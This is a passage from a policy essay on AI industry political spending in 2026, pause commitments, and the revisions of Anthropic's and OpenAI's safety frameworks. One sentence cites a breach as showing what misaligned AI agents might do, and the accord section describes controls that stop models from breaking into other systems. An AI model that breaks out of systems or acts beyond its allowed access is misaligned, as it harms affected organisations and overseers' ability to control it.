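The next month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the $100 million network, which would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. The network's main aim is a single federal law that would override stronger state ones, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in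 a database of technology companies' political spending.

President Trump took up the same cause in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law, and that same month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House also pressed a Republican legislator in Utah, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how he refused, criticized the super PACs' spending, and won his June 2026 race for the state Senate.

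None of these state laws would pause AI development, so opposing them is different from opposing a pause. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) also reports that Leading the Future says it supports regulation and only wants Congress to take the lead. Its position would amount to opposing any binding rules only if Congress overrode the states and put little in their place.

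The industry's allies lost the Senate vote almost completely, but Leading the Future didn't exist yet, so the vote doesn't show that election spending fails.

### Two rival networks

AI companies don't all want the same policy. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gifts eventually reached $40 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, although such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action is tied to the Public First network of super PACs, whose donors include Amodei and other Anthropic staff.

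The table shows what the main groups spent on candidates. The figures for the first two groups come from Citation Needed's database. The Public First figures come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and predate the November election. The Meta figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, and are from mid-2026.

| Group | Spent on candidates | Largest item | Other money |
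|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.6 million in 50 races | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | Raised $80.8 million in total |
| Public First | $23.3 million in 14 races | $13.2 million for Alex Bores | Its parent nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June |
| Meta's committees | $1.9 million | State races in Texas and Illinois | $65 million in two committees that had spent nothing |

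Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $75 million to Leading the Future. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the network still had just over $20 million after the election. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

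Groups that favored stronger regulation appear to have spent more on candidates than groups that opposed it, $44.4 million compared with $27.9 million by Gage's count. Trackers count differently, and Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future would narrow the gap, but the industry's political money clearly went to both sides.

Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the network's Republican arm also ran a television ad for the Texan that mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but never AI. Ads like these can leave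 a new member of Congress grateful to the people who paid for them, even though they can't win voters over to a policy they don't mention.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, $21.3 million of it on this race (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23.

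Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but nobody can say how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. Public First spent about $5 million more to support him than Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future said nothing to celebrate the result, which one observer quoted by Axios took as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat.

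The money may also have discouraged legislation, an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of races won and lost. Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks on him would deter other politicians from regulating AI, and a legislator might drop a bill for fear of facing an $8 million campaign. Unspent money can have the same effect, so Meta's $65 million might influence politicians while it sits in the bank. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees by June, over four times what they had spent.

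There is little evidence yet of how strong this deterrent is. Fiefia wasn't deterred, and after his defeat Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But politicians who were deterred would have no reason to announce it. Researchers could look for the effect by counting AI bills before and after the primary, and by checking whether legislators who expected a close race became less likely to sponsor one.

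### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which made the head of a leading AI company the most prominent advocate of slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
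2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because rivals that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble. Amodei also wrote that the pacing he proposes "does not mean halting model training."

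Altman matched the commitment on evaluators the same day, and the four biggest labs soon endorsed a slower pace. Chip stocks fell when markets next opened. The Irish Times opinion column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) called a slowdown the right decision, though a hard one practically and politically.

Critics questioned the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that an expensive race to build the most capable models may be a poor sales pitch. Others have long suspected Anthropic of seeking rules that would help its business, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above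 $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the critics' account and a sincere concern for safety equally well. A developer who feared the technology would also want rivals to slow down at the same time, because otherwise less cautious companies would take the lead. The companies' motives do not settle whether a slowdown is a good idea, but they matter more for predicting what the companies will do if slowing down becomes expensive.

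### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

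- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, and the meetings resemble part of his second. But the accord doesn't limit the pace of development, create legal requirements, or include his plan for agreement with other governments. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Opponents blocked a bill for mandatory review the same day.

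The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord's text mentions that governments might one day turn its measures into law, so both readings are possible.

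The industry's money might explain such a mild result. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had together given $25 million to Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and argues that the industry's earlier spending on Trump's administration brought clear "returns" in policy.

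However, the same events could have happened without the gifts. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the morning of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so gifts and friendly policies would go together even if the gifts changed nothing. A politician who changed position after receiving money, with no other good explanation, would be stronger evidence of influence. The accord is better evidence that the president and the industry wanted the same thing than that the gifts influenced him.

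### What happened in the November elections

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them, according to Gage. Of the three, it spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The other two losses were in Montana and North Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future, another pro-industry group, backed losing Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

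Opponents of the industry did much better, though party probably mattered more than AI money on either side. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups hostile to AI companies' political power, worked against ten candidates in total, and all ten lost. But nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. Public First's record is more informative because it supported candidates from both parties. Its network had the same message about AI safety in both, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.

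Win rates are also misleading because groups often spend money on candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats couldn't have changed who won, but it may have bought access to the winners.

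Even across the whole election, the link between money and victory depends on the measure used. In PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent, yet only 44 percent of the outside money in general elections backed a winner. Neither figure measures how much money affects results, because donors favor likely winners in some races and spend heavily in others where their candidate is in danger of losing.

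AI companies got few identifiable results from their political spending. Fortune (2026) reached that conclusion in June, after 35 elections, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future says it will continue through several elections and is looking ahead to 2028.

### Voters and data centers

Voters also rejected the industry directly on November 3, when they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. This is evidence against the view that local tax revenue and construction jobs will protect AI, because companies might have provided both in these places. The votes are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, since opponents tend to organize them where they expect to win. But a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent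 of Americans opposed a data center in their own area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life.

AI also mattered in races for Congress, although it is unclear how much. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more voters said the same of other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran.

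These results support Barnett's judgment that AI companies' influence is possible to reverse, though he rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Companies with tens of millions of dollars to spend couldn't save their favored candidates in close races or persuade towns to accept their buildings. They may still have more influence in Congress and the White House, where a few officials can stop a bill without asking voters. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether the election will change federal law.

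The elections did not test support for a pause either. Public First campaigned for stronger safeguards, and its main funder, Anthropic, rejects a full pause. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and its allies as objecting more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. People who vote against a data center may be worried about noise or their electricity bills. If enough towns refused data centers, companies would struggle to find sites for the largest training runs, and development might slow without anyone ordering it to. But a legislator could satisfy many of these voters by requiring data centers to pay for their own power and to be built farther from houses, and training could then continue as before.

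## Commitments to pause made in advance

Supporters of conditional commitments want companies and governments to agree on what would trigger a halt, and how they would respond, before many people rely on the AI systems concerned. For example, a government might announce that it will withdraw any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A hospital that knew this before it bought a model could keep enough clerks to cope if the model were withdrawn.

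Such a promise could also make it safer to wait for evidence. In the earlier illustration of whether to halt AI now or in a year, waiting was better if society's chance of failing to act on a warning was below 29 percent. A reliable promise lowers that chance, but officials who trust an unreliable one may pass up an earlier, cheaper halt.

### Why promises fail when they come due

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may announce a sensible policy and later have good reason to abandon it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a government wants to keep houses out of a flood plain and says it will never build flood defenses there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect them once they have moved in. They are right, since by then building a dam is better than letting the houses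 flood.

Dependence on AI could undermine a promise to pause in the same way. If a hospital doubted that the government would ever withdraw its AI model, it could save money by dismissing its clerks. Once enough hospitals had done so, withdrawing the model would cause many deaths, and the government would probably back down. Kydland and Prescott's example suggests banning building on the flood plain as a remedy. The equivalent for AI is to require hospitals to keep some capacity to operate without the model, so that the government could keep its promise without causing so many deaths.

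A company's promise can fail for a simpler reason. A developer has a financial reason to keep its promise only if

*h < r + p × f*

Here *h* is what the halt would cost the developer, *r* is the loss it would expect to suffer itself if it carried on, *f* is the penalty for breaking the promise, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that when the developer makes the promise, *h* is $1 billion and *r* is $4 billion. The developer may be sincere, and it needs no penalty to keep its word. If *h* has risen to $10 billion by the time the promise comes due, and *r* is unchanged, *p* × *f* must exceed $6 billion. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the penalty would have to be more than $12 billion.

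*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convincingly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and describes two problems with such promises. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but the gains from breaking it could grow to outweigh the damage to that reputation. The officials who made the promise may also change their minds or leave office. AI companies that promise to pause have both problems, since their revenue can multiply within a few years and their new shareholders may never have wanted the promise.

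Several features make a promise more likely to hold:

- A measurable trigger leaves less room to argue that the condition hasn't come about.
- An outside judge has less to lose by declaring that it has.
- An automatic response takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Japan's reactors, for instance, stopped for routine inspections and stayed off until their owners won approval to restart them.
- A penalty makes it expensive to carry on.
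- Rules that bind rivals equally remove the fear that a less careful company will take the lead.

Existing penalties may be too small to make companies comply. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. According to *The Law of Stop*, the maximum fine for refusing is 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of yearly revenue is about 11 days' worth. If one model earned most of a company's revenue, paying the fine could be cheaper than withdrawing the model for a month.

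Aviation shows that a halt can work without a measurable trigger. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause, and let them fly again only after specified repairs. The agency had no fixed rule about how many crashes should ground an aircraft, but it had legal authority, expertise and power over every airline. Even so, it acted two days after its Chinese counterpart and later than the other main regulators.

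### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with safeguards the company had to put in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

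Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists other revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a written argument that a model was safely below the threshold, and began making full assessments every six months instead of every three. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so not every revision weakened the policy. In May 2025, the same month it put its next security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding theft by more kinds of insiders. It justified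 the change by saying that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers in question.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
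- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may be the most likely case, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

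Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and no company could meet the strongest security standard alone. In the new policy, the company also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

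Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. A strict commitment can therefore distort the evidence a company provides about whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic clearly weakened its promise, but it is less clear how much protection was lost. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the detailed risk reports that the new policy requires. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such promise by an AI company as worthless. According to Anthropic, the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals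 didn't, had not yet arisen when it abandoned the promise, so the promise was never tested.

Even the remaining trigger has been hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. One way to cross it is for AI to double the overall pace of progress, so under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI doubled the speed of research while other causes halved it. This refinement may be reasonable, but a company has a conflict of interest when it revises a trigger that its models are approaching.

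Nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic delayed its next main training run anyway. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, at least when the pause is short and investors don't mind.

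### OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI has also made its commitment depend on what its rivals do. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 revision still calls for halting development at the most dangerous level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

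One company's use of such an exception can lead another to use its own. If a careless developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI might relax its safeguards in response, which would give a third company a reason to relax its own.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain no such exception. The companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. This wording is the firmest of the three, but each company sets the levels itself.

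| | Trigger | Promised response | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards fall behind the model's capabilities | Pause training | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A highly capable model, plus conditions about competitors | Delay development and release | No promise to delay without a clear lead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A high or critical level of capability | Withhold release, or halt development at the critical level | May adjust its requirements |
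| Seoul, 2024 | Risk above a limit the company sets | Don't develop or release the model | No exception |

Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and the main penalty for breaking the promise is a damaged reputation. *The Law of Stop* classes all these frameworks as non-binding. Anthropic's 2026 policy fits poorly with the commitments the company signed in Seoul, because the policy's promise to delay now depends on what competitors do.

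In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic partly agrees, stating in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

### Amodei's proposals for a speed limit

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that Congress write some of these promises into law. His outline covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules for the overall pace of development. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued.

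The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days after training it. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is experimenting with its own 14-day wait, which could also grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On a page updated two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed its July policy as current, so it could apparently drop the wait without amending any formal commitment. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman made a looser proposal on the day of the announcement, suggesting evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz.

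Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, but his plan would allow conditional pauses, since the government could block a company's training until it improved its safeguards. He also wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a conditional commitment, but a weak one, because only a change in Anthropic's own beliefs would trigger it.

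The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, welcomed the waiting period but thought it was far too short. Lifland gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain, of the delay if companies applied a waiting period to every improvement in their models.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
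| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A short wait repeated for every AI model would therefore do more than a single longer delay.

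The main disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small, while the AI Futures Project thinks this will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. It also doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is safe enough to train or release. It would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without making that judgment.

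### Who has the authority to stop a system

A promise to halt a dangerous system also requires someone with the power to halt it. The legal scholar Oren Perez studied 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI for *The Law of Stop*. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each incident separately under rules he had fixed beforehand, and he resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. He excluded incidents in which AI played only a minor part, which left 1,213.

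| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Somebody could have stopped it but didn't | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

The last two rows make up the 632 incidents mentioned earlier, in which a stop was possible but not yet available. The other 340 unstopped incidents fit the entrenchment argument better, because somebody already had the means to stop the system and didn't use them. The study doesn't show how often dependence was the reason.

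The figure of 506 is uncertain. The two language models agreed in only about 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez has no measure of how well they agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical. His rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although no technology can reliably screen them out. For autonomous AI systems, legal authority was the missing element in only 5 of 35 cases, so a law that let officials stop such a system would often be useless without better means of stopping it.

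Governments can sometimes improvise the authority to impose a pause. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all foreigners' access to that model and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It fully restored access on July 1, after training a filter that blocked a known way around the safeguards.

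This was a real and fast rollback, but few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic complained that the government hadn't followed a transparent process based on technical facts. A condition agreed in advance would have addressed part of that complaint, because Anthropic would have known what evidence would trigger a withdrawal and what it had to fix.

### Keeping a halt affordable

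Governments can also make a promise to pause easier to keep by holding down the cost of a halt. Barnett argues that they could preserve their ability to restrain AI at fairly small cost if they act soon. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using equipment from a handful of suppliers, so tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. But smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors count chips at military sites. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports a chip security bill.

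Governments should ideally start tracking chips before they announce the conditions for a pause. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a public promise to pause could encourage this. Governments should also test monitoring equipment early, so that rival countries trust it by the time a pause begins and don't insist on switching chips off.

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes limits on computing power that would also be least disruptive if imposed early, before anyone relied on the systems they forbid. His example of a limit for running a model is roughly the combined computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a single hospital would ever use.

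Organizations need fallback capacity that works, and they can be sure it does only by testing it. A hospital could switch its model off for one shift a month to see whether the clerks still knew the work and whether any other system depended on the model. But where AI saves lives, people could die during these tests. The hospital in MIRI's example, which saves 100 more lives a week with AI, would lose about 14 lives in each full day without it, even if its staff had kept all their old skills. For critical work, staff could instead do the task alongside the model, which would stay on to catch their mistakes. This would preserve their skills but wouldn't reveal every hidden dependence.

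### A sample clause and how it could fail

A law for one specific danger might read:

1. Before each release and every six months afterward, a government-funded evaluator tests whether a model, with its safeguards on, helps people without biological training complete laboratory steps like those needed to make a dangerous virus.
2. If they complete at least twice as many steps as a group using only an internet search, the developer withdraws the model within 72 hours and returns customers to the last model that passed.
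3. Hospitals and emergency services may keep the model for 60 days with its biological functions blocked, provided they have rehearsed working without it in the past year.
4. The developer may restore the model once the evaluator confirms that it passes.
5. A developer that misses the deadline gives up everything the model earns until it complies.
6. The same rules apply to every developer with customers in the country.

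This clause has a measurable trigger, an outside judge and a penalty that grows with the developer's revenue. It also makes withdrawal less disruptive by giving customers an older model and allowing critical services extra time.

The law could still fail in several ways. The laboratory test might take so long that customers had already moved to a newer model, as Anthropic found with its own trial. The last model that passed might be too old to do the hospital's work. Withdrawing a model wouldn't recover stolen copies, and the law wouldn't apply to a foreign developer whose model anyone could download. A president could also decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the law against TikTok.

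The 60-day exemption is probably the easiest part to erode. Hospitals would have good reason to ask for more time, and few politicians would want to refuse them. If hospitals expected an extension, they might stop taking the rehearsals seriously, and would then really need one when a model failed the test.
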